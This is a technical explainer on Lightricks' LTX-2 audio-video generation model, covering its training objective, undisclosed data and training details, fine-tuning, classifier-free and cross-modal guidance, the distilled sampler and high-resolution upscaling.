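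The encoder's size may not be the main problem. Another participant in the discussion reports that a rival video model, MiniMax H3, still works well after users replaced its 32-billion-parameter encoder with an 8-billion-parameter one. They say LTX-2.5 "still struggles" to keep track of who says what, and suspect that its 12-billion-parameter encoder is part of the cause.

Kabachuha also criticises the fixed prompt vectors. In some other models, text tokens pass through the main transformer alongside the image tokens, and every block revises them. The interpretation of an ambiguous phrase can then change as the scene takes shape, which can't happen in LTX-2. Including the text tokens in the self-attention requires extra computation at every step.

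LTX-2.5 also uses the connectors' output to choose a clip's length. A small network with about 1.9 million parameters predicts a duration in seconds, which the program converts to a permitted number of frames. In one check, reported in the notes to the diffusers update *LTX 2.5*, the network predicted 12.9 seconds from the video connector's output alone, 2.7 seconds from the audio connector's alone and 3.5 seconds from both. The two connectors evidently pass on different information from the same prompt, although the network is meant to use both outputs and may be unreliable with only one.

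## How the model was trained and what is undisclosed

Lightricks trained LTX-2 with flow matching, so the network learned to predict the direction from clean latents to noise. The paper mentions this only briefly, but the released trainer contains the full calculation.

### The objective for two signals

Let $x_v$ and $x_a$ be the clean video and audio latents of a training clip. The trainer draws random noise for each, $\varepsilon_v$ and $\varepsilon_a$, and mixes it in with weights of $1-\sigma$ for the latents and $\sigma$ for the noise. From the two mixtures, the transformer predicts a direction, or velocity, for each stream, $\hat u_v$ and $\hat u_a$. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is the sum of the two average squared errors:

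$$L=\frac{1}{n_v}\big\|\hat u_v-(\varepsilon_v-x_v)\big\|^2+\frac{1}{n_a}\big\|\hat u_a-(\varepsilon_a-x_a)\big\|^2$$

Here $n_v$ and $n_a$ count the numbers in the video and audio latents. With a single number in each stream and a noise level of 0.25, the calculation could run like this:

| | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Clean value | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Noise | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| Mixture | 0.5 | 0.4 |
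| Correct velocity | −1.2 | 0.8 |
| Predicted velocity | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Squared error | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The loss is 0.13, and training adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. A mixture of 0.5 could come from many combinations of clean value and noise, so the network can only do well by using the surrounding tokens, the caption and the other stream. The cross-modal layers connect the audio and video streams, so an error in the sound also changes the video stream's weights.

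The loss averages each stream separately, so video and audio count equally. The five-second example clip has 786,432 numbers in its video latents and about 16,000 in its audio latents, which gives each audio number about 49 times the weight of a video number. A single average over all the numbers would reduce audio's share of the weight to about 2 percent. Lightricks may have weighted the streams differently in its own training, since the trainer only shows how the company suggests others do it.

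### One noise level or two

The trainer draws one noise level per clip and uses it for both audio and video, as the copy of the code in Hugging Face's *Add files using upload-large-folder tool* shows. This suits generating both from a text prompt, but not generating video for an existing recording, which starts with clean audio ($\sigma_a=0$) and pure noise for the video ($\sigma_v=1$).

If training always used the same noise level for audio and video, it would never pair clean speech with a very noisy picture. The video stream might then learn to rely little on sound in the early steps, when the sound would be as noisy as the picture. The gates between the streams, which depend on the noise level, would also be untrained for this case. Drawing $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_a$ separately would cover it and every case in between.

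Lightricks may well have trained the model with different noise levels for audio and video. HaCohen and colleagues write that the cross-modal AdaLN helps "particularly when their diffusion timesteps or temporal resolutions differ", and it would be odd to design for that if the levels never differed in training. But they don't describe how they sampled the levels. The current trainer, described in LTX's *Training Modes*, can keep one stream clean while training the other. The clean stream gets a noise level of zero and adds nothing to the loss.

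In training LTX-Video, HaCohen and colleagues drew higher noise levels for clips with more tokens. At high resolution, neighbouring parts of a picture are nearly identical, and averaging them removes much of the noise. Averaging four equally noisy copies, for example, cuts the noise in half. Without the adjustment, too much of the training would go to easy cases. LTX-2's trainer passes only the video latents to the function that draws the noise level shared by video and audio. If that function follows the LTX-Video rule, raising the video resolution also adds noise to the audio in training, even though the number of audio tokens stays the same.

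The trainer also prepares the model to start a video from a user's picture. With a default probability of 10 percent, it adds no noise to the first latent frame and excludes that frame from the loss.

### The order of training

The LTX-2 paper gives only scattered details about the order of training. HaCohen and colleagues started from a pretrained 13-billion-parameter video transformer and added the audio stream. They trained the text projection only in a brief first stage, and trained the text connectors together with the two streams. In the conclusion they also credit "progressive joint training", a phrase that appears nowhere else in the paper. It could refer to rising resolution, longer clips or a gradual introduction of sound.

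The LTX-2 paper doesn't name the starting model. It may be LTXV-13B, a video-only model of the right size that Lightricks released in May 2025. LTX-Video's original text encoder was T5-XXL, an older language model from Google. If the starting model also used T5-XXL, the video stream's text layers had to adapt to Gemma, which could be one reason for the short first stage.

It's also unclear how Lightricks began training the audio stream. Low and colleagues trained Ovi's audio stream on sound alone before connecting it to the video stream. If Lightricks connected an untrained audio stream to a trained video stream, the first signals through the cross-modal layers would have been meaningless and could have degraded the video. Keeping the gates almost closed at first would prevent that, but HaCohen and colleagues don't mention either approach.

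### Clips with informative sound

LTX-2's training data is a subset of LTX-Video's, limited to clips with "significant and informative audio components". HaCohen and colleagues don't explain how they identified such clips. They suggest that the balance of visual and auditory content is good, but give no figures for speech, music or other sound.

The original dataset had already gone through filters designed for silent video. To build one of them, the LTX-Video team had people pick the better-looking image in tens of thousands of pairs, then trained a network to give scores that agree with their choices. The two images in each pair shared at least one main label, which reduced the risk that the filter would favour some subjects over others. The team also removed videos with little motion. A still shot of a radio playing would probably fail that test however good its sound was. HaCohen and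 colleagues describe no filter for recording quality, so the data may partly explain why LTX-2's audio is weaker without speech.

### Why the captions matter for sound

For LTX-2, HaCohen and colleagues built a new captioning system that describes both picture and sound. Its captions cover camera motion, lighting and what people do, as well as music and ambient sounds. They also include an exact transcript of any dialogue, with the speaker, language and accent.

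The captions determine which sounds a prompt can control. Suppose the training data included a clip of the woman at the bus stop with the caption "A woman speaks while she waits for a bus". Thousands of different sentences fit that caption, so it doesn't help the network predict the sound of her particular sentence. If every caption were like this, the model could learn to produce speech, but it would have no examples that connect written words with their sound. If the caption includes her words, "The last one has gone", the network can use them to reduce the audio error, and training strengthens the connection. The same applies to the rain on the shelter and to the woman's accent.

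LTX-Video didn't need such detail. One sample prompt in its paper describes a woman looking "back up as she speaks", with no mention of what she says.

HaCohen and colleagues wanted captions to describe only what a viewer can see and hear, "without emotional interpretation". A prompt for "slow piano" should therefore be closer to the training captions than one for "heartbreaking music". Lightricks likewise advises keeping prompts "literal and precise". Emotional words may still work, since Gemma learned from ordinary text how they relate to signs such as tears and shouting.

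The paper gives no error rate for the captioner. Captions that identify the wrong speaker would be particularly harmful, because they would teach the model to connect a line of dialogue with the wrong face. This could be another cause of the speaker mix-ups that HaCohen and colleagues report.

The LTX-2 paper also warns that speech may be less accurate in languages and dialects with little training data, but doesn't name them. The metadata in Lightricks' model card lists nine languages, including Japanese, Korean and Portuguese, but the card's description of the model lists only English.

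### Where the data came from

The LTX-Video paper gives the most specific account of the data's origin, in one sentence that describes "publicly available data, supplemented with licensed material". Publicly available data is data that people can access, whether or not its owners agreed to its use in training.

More is known about the licensed data. Shutterstock (2024) announced in December that Lightricks would train its video model on HD and 4K footage from Shutterstock's library. The deal used a new "research license", meant for companies that want to develop a model before they commit to a full commercial one. Farbman also mentioned agreements with "major broadcasters and key content providers", but didn't name them. In its press release for LTXV-13B, LTX also named Getty Images as a partner.

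SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that LTXV-13B "was trained on a curated dataset" from Getty and Shutterstock and that its outputs carried no risk of copyright infringement. The company's release claims only that such partnerships gave it access to a large library of footage. The claim that LTX-2 was trained on fully licensed data is hard to reconcile with the paper, because HaCohen and colleagues say they used part of the LTX-Video dataset, which included public data.

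The licensed share of LTX-2's data could be higher or lower than LTX-Video's. Stock footage often has no sound, so the selection for informative audio may have removed much of it, while broadcasters' footage usually has sound. LTX tells customers that their content may help train its models, but this doesn't show that customers' clips went into the January release.

### What Lightricks has not published

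The gaps limit what outsiders can conclude about the model:

| Not published | Question left open |
|---|---|
| Hours of video and sound | Is audio without speech weaker for lack of data? |
| Computing power used | What would it cost to train a similar model? |
| Training schedule | What does "progressive" mean? |
| Loss weights | Did picture and sound count equally? |
| Ablations (tests that remove or change one part) | Which design choices improve the results? |
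| Safety tests | How easily does the model produce harmful clips? |

The LTX-2 paper includes no ablations for the audio stream's width, the cross-modal layers or the thinking tokens, although these are its main new ideas. Of the paper's omissions, this one matters most for understanding the design. The earlier LTX-Video paper included a few ablations, such as a comparison of two ways to space the rotation speeds that encode position.

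A rough estimate of the computing power is possible for one clip. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token. With 14 billion weights in the video stream and 6,144 video tokens, the example clip needs

$$6\times14\times10^{9}\times6{,}144\approx5\times10^{14}\ \text{operations}$$

This would take an H100 graphics processor perhaps one or two seconds. A hundred million training clips of this size, counting repeats, would take around 40,000 hours on one processor. But Lightricks hasn't published the number of clips, their size or how often it repeated them, so the true total could be many times higher or lower.

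The company left similar gaps with its earlier model, LTX-Video. The European Open Source AI Index, an independent database, found no explicit description of the model's data sources and little detail on its training setup. The entry wrongly attributes the model to Alibaba Cloud in one place, but the LTX-Video paper supports both findings.

Lightricks has disclosed even less about later training. According to LTX's *Official AI Information* (2026), LTX-2.5 uses a larger dataset and a further stage of reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to produce clips that people prefer. The page still links to the January paper as the technical report, but that paper covers neither change.

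### Bias and deceptive media

HaCohen and colleagues acknowledge that LTX-2 reflects biases in its training data and that these may appear in both picture and sound. For example, prompts for a doctor might usually produce the same kind of face and accent. They report no measurements of these biases. In the model card, Lightricks adds that the model may amplify existing biases and produce offensive content.

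They also warn that people could use realistic synthetic clips to deceive or manipulate others. They say responsible use requires users to disclose that a clip is synthetic and to follow safety guidelines. They leave bias reduction, ways to verify authenticity and better traceability to future work.

That leaves much of the responsibility with users. LTX's *Content and Acceptable Use Policy* forbids false information intended to deceive, and the company can block requests on its own services, but not when someone runs the weights on their own computer. The risk also goes beyond prompts because users can train the model on a likeness, including "sound+appearance", which the model card says can take less than an hour in many settings. With enough footage of a real person, someone could presumably use this to imitate their face and voice together. HaCohen and colleagues don't discuss that possibility.

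### What outsiders can train

Most users of the trainer will make a LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to some of them. For a weight matrix $W$ of width $d$, the correction is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times d}$$

At $d=4{,}096$ and a rank $r$ of 32, $A$ and $B$ together have about 262,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. LTX recommends a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, but a LoRA can be trained on a 32-gigabyte consumer card with reduced precision and a lower rank. Full fine-tuning, which changes the transformer's own weights, takes several processors, such as four to eight H100s.

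The first version of the trainer supported only text-to-video and video-to-video, with optional training on sound. By July 2026, LTX had replaced it with a more flexible trainer that also works with the January model, according to LTX's *Quick Start*. Users choose whether to generate or freeze each of the audio and video streams. Freezing the video and training the audio teaches the model to add foley, so someone with well-recorded footage of footsteps could try to improve one of LTX-2's weaker areas. Other settings train the model to extend a clip, fill in a missing area or generate sound without a picture.

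Users can also train an in-context LoRA (IC-LoRA) on pairs of videos. The trainer places the clean latents of a reference video, such as an outline drawing of a scene, alongside the noisy latents of the finished version. The video tokens can attend to the reference, and only errors in the finished version count towards the loss. The model can learn to follow outlines, restore colour or remove blur this way.

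LTX describes full fine-tuning as updating "all model parameters", but the trainer code saves only the transformer. The two VAEs, the vocoder and Gemma stay unchanged, so fine-tuning can't restore detail that the video VAE discards or extend the frequency range of the sound.

Outsiders can't repeat the original training without the data, but they can test some of its design choices on a smaller scale. The trainer comes with instructions for writing custom training methods. For example, they could fine-tune two copies of LTX-2 on the same clips, one with a shared noise level and one with separate levels, and compare how well each makes a video for an existing recording.

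## Generating a clip with denoising steps and guidance

At each denoising step, the program that makes a clip also applies guidance, a set of techniques that exaggerate the effect of the prompt or of one stream on the other. Guidance requires extra runs of the transformer.

### The sampling loop

Let $x_v$ and $x_a$ be the current video and audio latents, and let the noise levels fall from $\sigma_0=1$ to $\sigma_N=0$ over $N$ steps. The program does the following:

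1. Encode the prompt, along with a negative prompt that lists unwanted features such as "glitchy" or "low quality".
2. Fill $x_v$ and $x_a$ with random noise.
3. Run the transformer on both sets of latents at noise level $\sigma_k$. One run gives a predicted velocity for each stream.
4. Run the transformer again with some information missing, once for each kind of guidance.
5. For each stream, combine the predictions into a guided velocity, $\hat u_v$ or $\hat u_a$.
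6. Take an Euler step in both streams:

$$x_v\leftarrow x_v+(\sigma_{k+1}-\sigma_k)\,\hat u_v,\qquad x_a\leftarrow x_a+(\sigma_{k+1}-\sigma_k)\,\hat u_a$$

7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the noise level reaches zero.
8. Decode the latents into frames and a waveform.

An Euler step follows the current direction in a straight line to the next noise level. Each prediction also implies an estimate of the finished latents, $\hat x_0=x-\sigma\hat u$, and the step amounts to mixing that estimate into the current latents:

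$$x_{k+1}=\frac{\sigma_{k+1}}{\sigma_k}\,x_k+\Big(1-\frac{\sigma_{k+1}}{\sigma_k}\Big)\hat x_0$$

Going from a noise level of 0.5 to 0.4, for example, keeps 80 percent of the current latents and adds 20 percent of the estimate. If the estimate puts the woman's mouth in the wrong position, later steps can still correct it.

An example in Lightricks' *LTX-2 Pipelines*, the documentation for its generation programs, uses 40 steps, while the diffusers library defaults to 30. The code adapts the spacing of the noise levels to the number of tokens. Lightricks also offers a second-order sampler, which typically needs fewer steps for a similar result. Second-order methods normally make an extra prediction within each step to account for the change in direction, so halving the steps doesn't halve the computation. This sampler also adds new noise during denoising, whereas with Euler steps all the randomness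 comes from the starting noise.

### Guidance from the prompt and from the other stream

HaCohen and colleagues extend classifier-free guidance, a standard technique in image generation. The basic version makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference. LTX-2 does the same with the link between picture and sound. For each stream, the guided prediction is

$$\hat{\mathcal M}=\mathcal M(x,t,m)+s_t\big(\mathcal M(x,t,m)-\mathcal M(x,\varnothing,m)\big)+s_m\big(\mathcal M(x,t,m)-\mathcal M(x,t,\varnothing)\big)$$

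Here $x$ is the stream's own latents, $t$ is the prompt, $m$ is the information from the other stream, and $\varnothing$ marks a missing input.

The text term compares the full prediction with one made without the prompt. In the bus stop example, the video stream still makes this second prediction from its half-finished picture and the sound, but without the description of a woman or a shelter. Adding the difference between the two predictions, scaled by the strength $s_t$, pushes the picture towards the description.

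The cross-modal term, with strength $s_m$, compares the full prediction with one made while the audio-video cross-attention is off. In that second prediction, the video stream still has the woman's words from the prompt, but not when each syllable occurs in the audio stream. The difference between the predictions therefore contains much of the timing information, and adding it pushes the lip movements towards matching the voice.

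For all their results, HaCohen and colleagues used $s_t=3$ and $s_m=3$ in the video stream, and $s_t=7$ and $s_m=3$ in the audio stream. Suppose that for one number in the video latents the full prediction is 1.0, the prediction without text is 0.8 and the prediction without sound is 0.9. The guided prediction is then

$$1.0+3\,(1.0-0.8)+3\,(1.0-0.9)=1.9$$

The result is larger than any of the three predictions because guidance extrapolates. In a step from a noise level of 0.5 to 0.4, this number falls by 0.19 instead of 0.10.

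The formula also has an interpretation in terms of probability. If every prediction were exact, the guided one would point, at each noise level, towards latents with a high value of

$$p(x\mid t,m)\left(\frac{p(x\mid t,m)}{p(x\mid m)}\right)^{s_t}\left(\frac{p(x\mid t,m)}{p(x\mid t)}\right)^{s_m}$$

By Bayes' rule, the last fraction is proportional to $p(m\mid x,t)$, the probability of the current sound given this picture and the prompt. Suppose the sound is twice as likely with one mouth shape as with another. At $s_m=3$, guidance multiplies the first shape's existing advantage by $2^3=8$. The main risk of strong guidance is that, for the same reason, unusual but natural combinations almost disappear.

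The interpretation is only approximate for LTX-2. Classifier-free guidance normally relies on training the model without captions on a small share of the clips, so that it learns to predict without a prompt. HaCohen and colleagues don't mention omitting captions or turning off the cross-modal layers during training. If the model never trained with those layers off, the comparison run uses a damaged network that hasn't learned $p(x\mid t)$. Moving away from a damaged network's prediction can still help, and Lightricks' code uses another form of guidance that deliberately damages the network for this purpose.

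### Spatio-temporal guidance

The code adds a third term, spatio-temporal guidance (STG), that the paper's formula lacks. STG compares the full prediction with one from a weakened version of the transformer. In one chosen block, the weakened version skips the averaging in self-attention, so each token's output is its own value vector ($\text{out}_i=z_i$), with no information from the rest of its stream. The tokens for the left and right halves of the shelter's roof might then develop slightly differently, and the roof could bend or break apart. Pushing the full prediction away from the weakened one should make such faults less likely. LTX recommends increasing the strength of STG when rigid objects break up.

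For the January model, Lightricks recommends applying STG in block 29. Its documentation wrongly calls this the last block. The code counts from 0, so block 29 is the thirtieth of the transformer's 48 blocks. For LTX-2.3, Lightricks recommends block 28.

### Why a scale of 3 can mean two different strengths

The code weights the text and cross-modal terms by one less than the scale a user sets, as the copy of Lightricks' code on Hugging Face shows. Let $y$ be the full prediction, and let $y_t$, $y_m$ and $y_s$ be the ones without text, without the other stream and with weakened self-attention. The code computes

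$$\hat y=y+(w_t-1)(y-y_t)+(w_m-1)(y-y_m)+w_s\,(y-y_s)$$

In the code, a text or cross-modal scale of 1 therefore switches that guidance off, whereas in the paper's formula the value is 0. The diffusers library follows the code's convention. The code doesn't subtract 1 from the STG scale, so 0 switches STG off.

The same number is thus weaker in the code than in the paper. With the three predictions from the example, and leaving STG aside, the difference looks like this:

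| Text and cross-modal scales | Paper's formula | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 (video) | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 7 and 3 (audio) | 2.7 | 2.4 |

It's unclear which strengths produced the paper's results. Lightricks recommends code settings of 3 and 3 for video and 7 and 3 for audio, the same numbers as in the paper. HaCohen and colleagues probably reported their code settings next to a formula that uses a different convention. In that case, the values in the paper's notation were 2 and 2 for video and 6 and 2 for audio. If the formula is correct as printed, reproducing the results requires code settings of 4 and 4 for video and 8 and 4 for audio.

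Setting the cross-modal scale to 0 in Lightricks' code makes the factor −1, so without other guidance the result is $y-(y-y_m)=y_m$, the prediction with the streams disconnected. A scale of 1.0 turns cross-modal guidance off. The Lightricks model card for LTX-2.5 could lead readers to use 0 because it describes this guidance as "zeroed" for the distilled model, although the sample code below it correctly uses 1.0.

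The code also differs from the paper in the comparison run used for text guidance. HaCohen and colleagues describe this run as having no prompt, but according to Hugging Face's documentation, it uses the negative prompt. If the negative prompt includes "glitchy", text guidance pushes the clip away from glitches as well as towards the description.

Strong guidance can make the latents too extreme, which produces oversaturated or overexposed pictures. To limit this, the code multiplies the guided prediction by

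$$r\,\frac{\text{std}(y)}{\text{std}(\hat y)}+(1-r)$$

where std is the standard deviation and the recommended $r$ is 0.7. If guidance has increased the spread of the values by 60 percent, the factor is about 0.74, which leaves an increase of 18 percent. The code applies guidance and rescaling to the estimates of the clean latents, $\hat x_0$, not to the velocities. For guidance alone this makes no difference, because the weights on the predictions add up to one. It does affect the rescaling, since the two kinds of prediction have different spreads.

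### How many runs a clip needs

Each run of the transformer processes both the video and audio streams, so they can share each comparison run. The paper's formula requires three runs per step, and STG adds a fourth.

| | Steps | Runs per step | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model without guidance | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Text guidance only | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Text and cross-modal guidance | 40 | 3 | 120 |
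| All three kinds | 40 | 4 | 160 |
| Distilled model | 8 | 1 | 8 |

Because the runs are shared, the program removes the prompt from both streams, which also changes the information that the video stream receives from the audio stream. The $m$ in the paper's text term therefore differs slightly between the two predictions.

Each stream has its own guidance scales, but changing one stream's scales also affects the other stream. Within a step, the program combines each stream's predictions separately. At the next step, each stream attends to the other's new latents, so stronger text guidance for the video changes what the audio has to match. LTX therefore overstates the separation when it says users can tune video and audio separately "without trade-offs".

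### Does cross-modal guidance improve synchronization?

HaCohen and colleagues report that a higher $s_m$ improves both the timing and the match in meaning between picture and sound, but they give no figures and don't compare clips made with and without it. In its practical advice, LTX describes the setting as a control for synchronization that is useful for lip movements and rhythmic motion, and says lower values allow "looser, more natural coupling". LTX's *PyTorch API* gives a range of 1 to 3 for the scale, so the recommended setting of 3 is at the top of that range.

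The claim is plausible because the comparison run removes the exchange that keeps the streams synchronized. But the two predictions differ in more than timing. The sound of a shout might also make the mouth open wider or the gestures larger, and guidance exaggerates those effects too. A very high guidance scale could produce speech that is well synchronized but looks overacted.

This would be much easier to test than most of LTX-2's design choices because it requires no training. Someone could generate clips from the same prompts and starting noise at scales of 1, 2, 3 and 5, then measure the delay between visible impacts and their sounds. Viewers could separately rate how natural the movement looks. The results would show whether 3 is a good compromise between synchronization and natural movement.

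### The distilled model

Distillation can reduce the number of steps and also train a network to reproduce guided results directly, without comparison runs. The LTX-2 paper doesn't describe how Lightricks distilled the model, but the released distilled version needs eight steps and no guidance. At the same resolution, it uses a twentieth as many transformer runs as the case with the most runs in the table.

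The eight steps are very uneven. A copy of the diffusers settings that the user salmankhanpm uploaded lists the starting noise level of each:

| Step | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| 2 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| 3 | 0.988 | 0.981 |
| 4 | 0.981 | 0.975 |
| 5 | 0.975 | 0.909 |
| 6 | 0.909 | 0.725 |
| 7 | 0.725 | 0.422 |
| 8 | 0.422 | 0 |

The first four of the eight steps lower the noise level by only 2.5 percentage points, but they settle the layout of the scene. At a noise level of 0.975, a single number in the latents is almost pure noise. Averaging over the 6,144 video tokens of the five-second example clip, however, shrinks the noise by a factor of about 78, to 0.012, while anything all the tokens share keeps its weight of 0.025. Broad features such as overall brightness can therefore already stand out. The last step lowers the noise level by 42 percentage points, so the network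 has to fill in the remaining detail with no later step to correct it.

The distilled model learned this particular schedule, so a user can't just ask for more steps. Lightricks warns in its LTX-2.5 model card that giving a number of steps instead of the fixed noise levels would "quietly cost quality". The negative prompt also has no effect, because there is no comparison run, and the separate controls for prompt, synchronization and structure are unavailable. A user therefore can't raise the cross-modal scale to try to correct lips that are slightly out of time with the voice.

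Picture quality is probably lower as well. Lightricks calls the distilled program its fastest, "with good quality", but recommends the full model for production work. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide For LTX-2 In ComfyUI* presents the eight-step version as a way to explore ideas quickly. Testing prompts with the distilled model and switching to the full one for the final clip might be sensible, although the same starting noise won't necessarily give the same scene in both.

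Users of the diffusers library have to turn guidance off themselves. One example in Hugging Face's documentation for the distilled January model sets only the video's text scale to 1. The library's current defaults would leave the audio's text scale at 7, cross-modal guidance at 3 and STG at 1. Anyone who copies the example could lose much of the model's speed and apply guidance it doesn't need. The LTX-2.5 model card explicitly switches off all six scales.

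### Making a video for a recording

The same network can generate one signal to fit another because the program can choose which latents to replace with noise. Each token gets a mask value $\mu$, which is 1 if the program should generate the token and 0 if it should keep it. The starting latents are

$$x=\mu\,\varepsilon+(1-\mu)\,x_0$$

where $x_0$ is the supplied material after encoding and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. For ordinary generation, every $\mu$ is 1.

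To make a video for a recording, the program encodes the recording and sets $\mu=0$ for all audio tokens and $\mu=1$ for all video tokens, so the sampling loop changes only the video. LTX's *Audio to Video* explains that the program keeps the audio fixed in both stages, including the later high-resolution one, and saves the original recording with the finished video. The audio VAE and the vocoder therefore don't degrade the sound.

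The program also has to give the transformer the right noise level for each stream. In *Add audio to video conditioning*, a code change for an independent version of the software, the developer sets the audio's noise level to zero to mark it as clean. If the network has learned to handle this combination, which the paper leaves open, the video stream's prediction is the average direction from data to noise for this particular recording,

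$$\mathbb E\big[\varepsilon_v-v\;\big|\;x_v,a,t\big]$$

where $v$ is the clean video, $\varepsilon_v$ its noise, $a$ the recording and $t$ the prompt. Following that direction in small steps produces samples from $p(v\mid a,t)$, the range of videos that suit the recording and the prompt.

Another option is to add noise to the recording at every step so that its noise level matches the video's. This would suit a model trained only with equal noise levels. But the early steps, which settle the layout and much of the movement, would then have only a very noisy version of the speech.

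The January model may make less use of a clean recording than its successors do. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the model's cross-modal layers used each stream's own noise level instead of the other stream's. The gate on incoming sound would then have the same value at the first step whether the audio was clean speech or pure noise.

A fixed recording doesn't guarantee good lip movements. In *A2Vid two-stage (LTX-2.5)*, the user bgyngell reports giving Lightricks' own program a portrait and a speech recording. After the high-resolution stage, every frame but the first turned into coloured squares. Without that stage, the video was a coherent talking-head shot, but the lips didn't move. This is one unresolved report about a later model, and a faulty setup could explain it.

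### Adding sound and redoing part of a clip

Adding sound to a finished video reverses the mask, with $\mu=0$ for video and $\mu=1$ for audio. Lightricks lists no ready-made program specifically for this. The closest is Retake, which regenerates a chosen part of an existing clip and has separate switches for picture and sound. Selecting the whole clip and switching off picture regeneration should do the same job, at least if the video already has a soundtrack.

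Retake normally sets $\mu=1$ only for tokens between a start and an end time. LTX says Retake regenerates everything in that window from the prompt and preserves the rest. The preserved tokens still take part in attention, so the new section can match the woman's coat, her voice and the sound of the rain in the sections before and after it.

The two switches suit different repairs. Replacing only the sound could make the rain sound like hail, but changing what the woman says normally requires regenerating both sound and picture, because her lips would otherwise still form the old words. Replacing only the picture could correct lips that don't match a good recording.

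The edges of the window are less precise for video than for audio because the mask applies to whole tokens, and at 24 frames per second a video token covers about eight times as much time as an audio token.

Starting a video from a photograph also works by keeping some latents fixed, in this case those of the first latent frame. According to Hugging Face's documentation, an image placed in a later latent frame tends to produce eight nearly motionless video frames. Before encoding a photograph, the diffusers library compresses it like a video frame, because the training data was compressed and a very sharp, clean photograph could differ from anything in it.

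## Reaching 1080p, 4K and 20 seconds

At 24 frames per second, a 20-second clip has 481 frames, or 61 latent frames. At 960 by 544 pixels, each latent frame has 30 × 17 = 510 positions, so the clip has 31,110 video tokens. The sound adds only about 500 tokens at any resolution.

| Picture size | Video tokens | Pairs in self-attention | Arithmetic per transformer run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 960 × 544 | 31,110 | 0.97 billion | 1 |
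| 1920 × 1088 | 124,440 | 15.5 billion | 10 |
| 3840 × 2176 | 497,760 | 248 billion | 133 |

The frame heights are 1088 and 2176 pixels rather than 1080 and 2160 because LTX-2 requires multiples of 32. A program that delivers standard sizes has to crop the extra rows.

The last column is a rough count that sets the smallest clip to 1. In each block, a video token passes through about $16d^2$ weights, where $d=4{,}096$ is the width of the video stream. This takes $32d^2$ operations. Comparing the token with all $N$ video tokens and averaging their values takes another $4Nd$, so the ratio of pairwise work to everything else is

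$$\frac{4Nd}{32d^2}=\frac{N}{8d}=\frac{N}{32{,}768}$$

Pairwise work is only 16 percent of the arithmetic for the five-second example clip, which has 6,144 video tokens. For a 20-second clip, it is about half at 960 by 544, 79 percent at 1080p and 94 percent at 4K.

Memory is a problem too. Storing one head's attention weights at 4K would take almost 500 gigabytes, so attention software computes them in pieces without storing them all. But each block's feed-forward layer expands every video token to 16,384 numbers. At 16 bits per number, that takes 1 gigabyte for the smallest clip, 4 at 1080p and 16 at 4K, in addition to 38 gigabytes for the transformer's weights.

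### From a small base clip to 1080p

HaCohen and colleagues reduce the computation needed by doing most of the denoising at low resolution. The program first generates a base clip of about 0.5 megapixels, or roughly 960 by 544 pixels. This clip determines the composition, the movement and the basic synchronization of picture and sound. The early denoising steps determine little else, so running them at full resolution would mostly waste computation.

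The small picture makes lip movements harder to generate, though. If the woman at the bus stop has a mouth 40 pixels wide in the finished 1080p clip, it is 20 pixels wide in the base clip, less than the width of one video token. *LTX Video 2*, a digest of users' Discord messages, recommends at least 1280 by 720 and warns that lower resolutions tend to perform poorly. That advice may apply mainly to clips that go straight from the base resolution to the decoder.

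Next, a latent upscaler doubles the width and height of the video latents. The upscaler has to be a trained network because each latent vector describes the pattern inside a block of 32 by 32 pixels. Copying the vector into four neighbouring positions would produce four small copies of the pattern instead of one large one. The program could instead decode the clip, enlarge the frames and encode them again, but that would require two more passes through the VAE.

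HaCohen and colleagues say the upscaler maintains "auditory alignment". In the two-stage example from Hugging Face's documentation, the upscaler receives only the video latents, not the audio or the prompt. It can therefore preserve the alignment by keeping the movement unchanged, but it can't correct lips that are out of sync with the audio.

The upscaled latents still lack fine detail such as skin texture. The program divides them into overlapping tiles, each covering part of the picture for part of the clip, and the main transformer adds the missing detail to each tile separately. The program then blends the tiles, and the VAE decodes the result.

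Four tiles the size of the base clip would cover a 1080p picture. Without overlap, they would need 3.9 billion pairs in self-attention instead of 15.5 billion. Total arithmetic would fall by about 60 percent, and the transformer would need memory for only one tile at a time. Overlaps reduce the saving. HaCohen and colleagues don't give the tile size, the amount of overlap or the noise level at which refinement starts.

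### Where tiles can fail

Each tile is a separate random sample, so two tiles can add different details to the area they share. Suppose one draws the bricks behind the bus stop slightly higher than the other. Blending them averages the two patterns. If the added details are independent and equally strong, with standard deviation $s$, and one tile has weight $w$, the strength of the blended detail is

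$$s\sqrt{w^2+(1-w)^2}$$

In the middle of the overlap, where $w=0.5$, this is 71 percent of the original strength, so the picture could look softer there. Using the same starting noise in the shared area should bring the two versions closer together, but the paper doesn't say whether LTX-2 does this.

Tiles that follow one another in time have a similar problem. The weave of the woman's coat might dissolve into a slightly different weave after the first few seconds. A viewer could see this as flicker or a slow change in the material.

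A tile may also show only part of what the prompt describes. If the transformer gets the full prompt for a tile that contains just the roof of the shelter, it may add a speaking woman among the raindrops. The upscaled latents help prevent this because they already contain a roof, but they have less effect as the program adds more noise before refinement.

Tiling also complicates the audio. Four tiles may cover the same moment, and if the transformer denoised the audio along with each of them, it would produce four soundtracks for that moment. The program could instead keep the base clip's audio fixed, or refine the audio in only one tile. HaCohen and colleagues don't explain which method they use, and they show no comparison of tiled and untiled clips.

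### The simpler method in the released code

Lightricks lists eight generation programs in its code repository and recommends a two-stage one for production quality. None of their descriptions mentions refinement in tiles. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the second stage processes the whole clip at full resolution. This avoids seams between tiles but requires more memory.

For the full model, the procedure is:

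1. Generate picture and sound at half the final width and height, with guidance.
2. Double the width and height of the video latents.
3. Add noise to the video and audio latents.
4. Remove the noise in three steps without guidance, using the distilled LoRA.
5. Decode the result.

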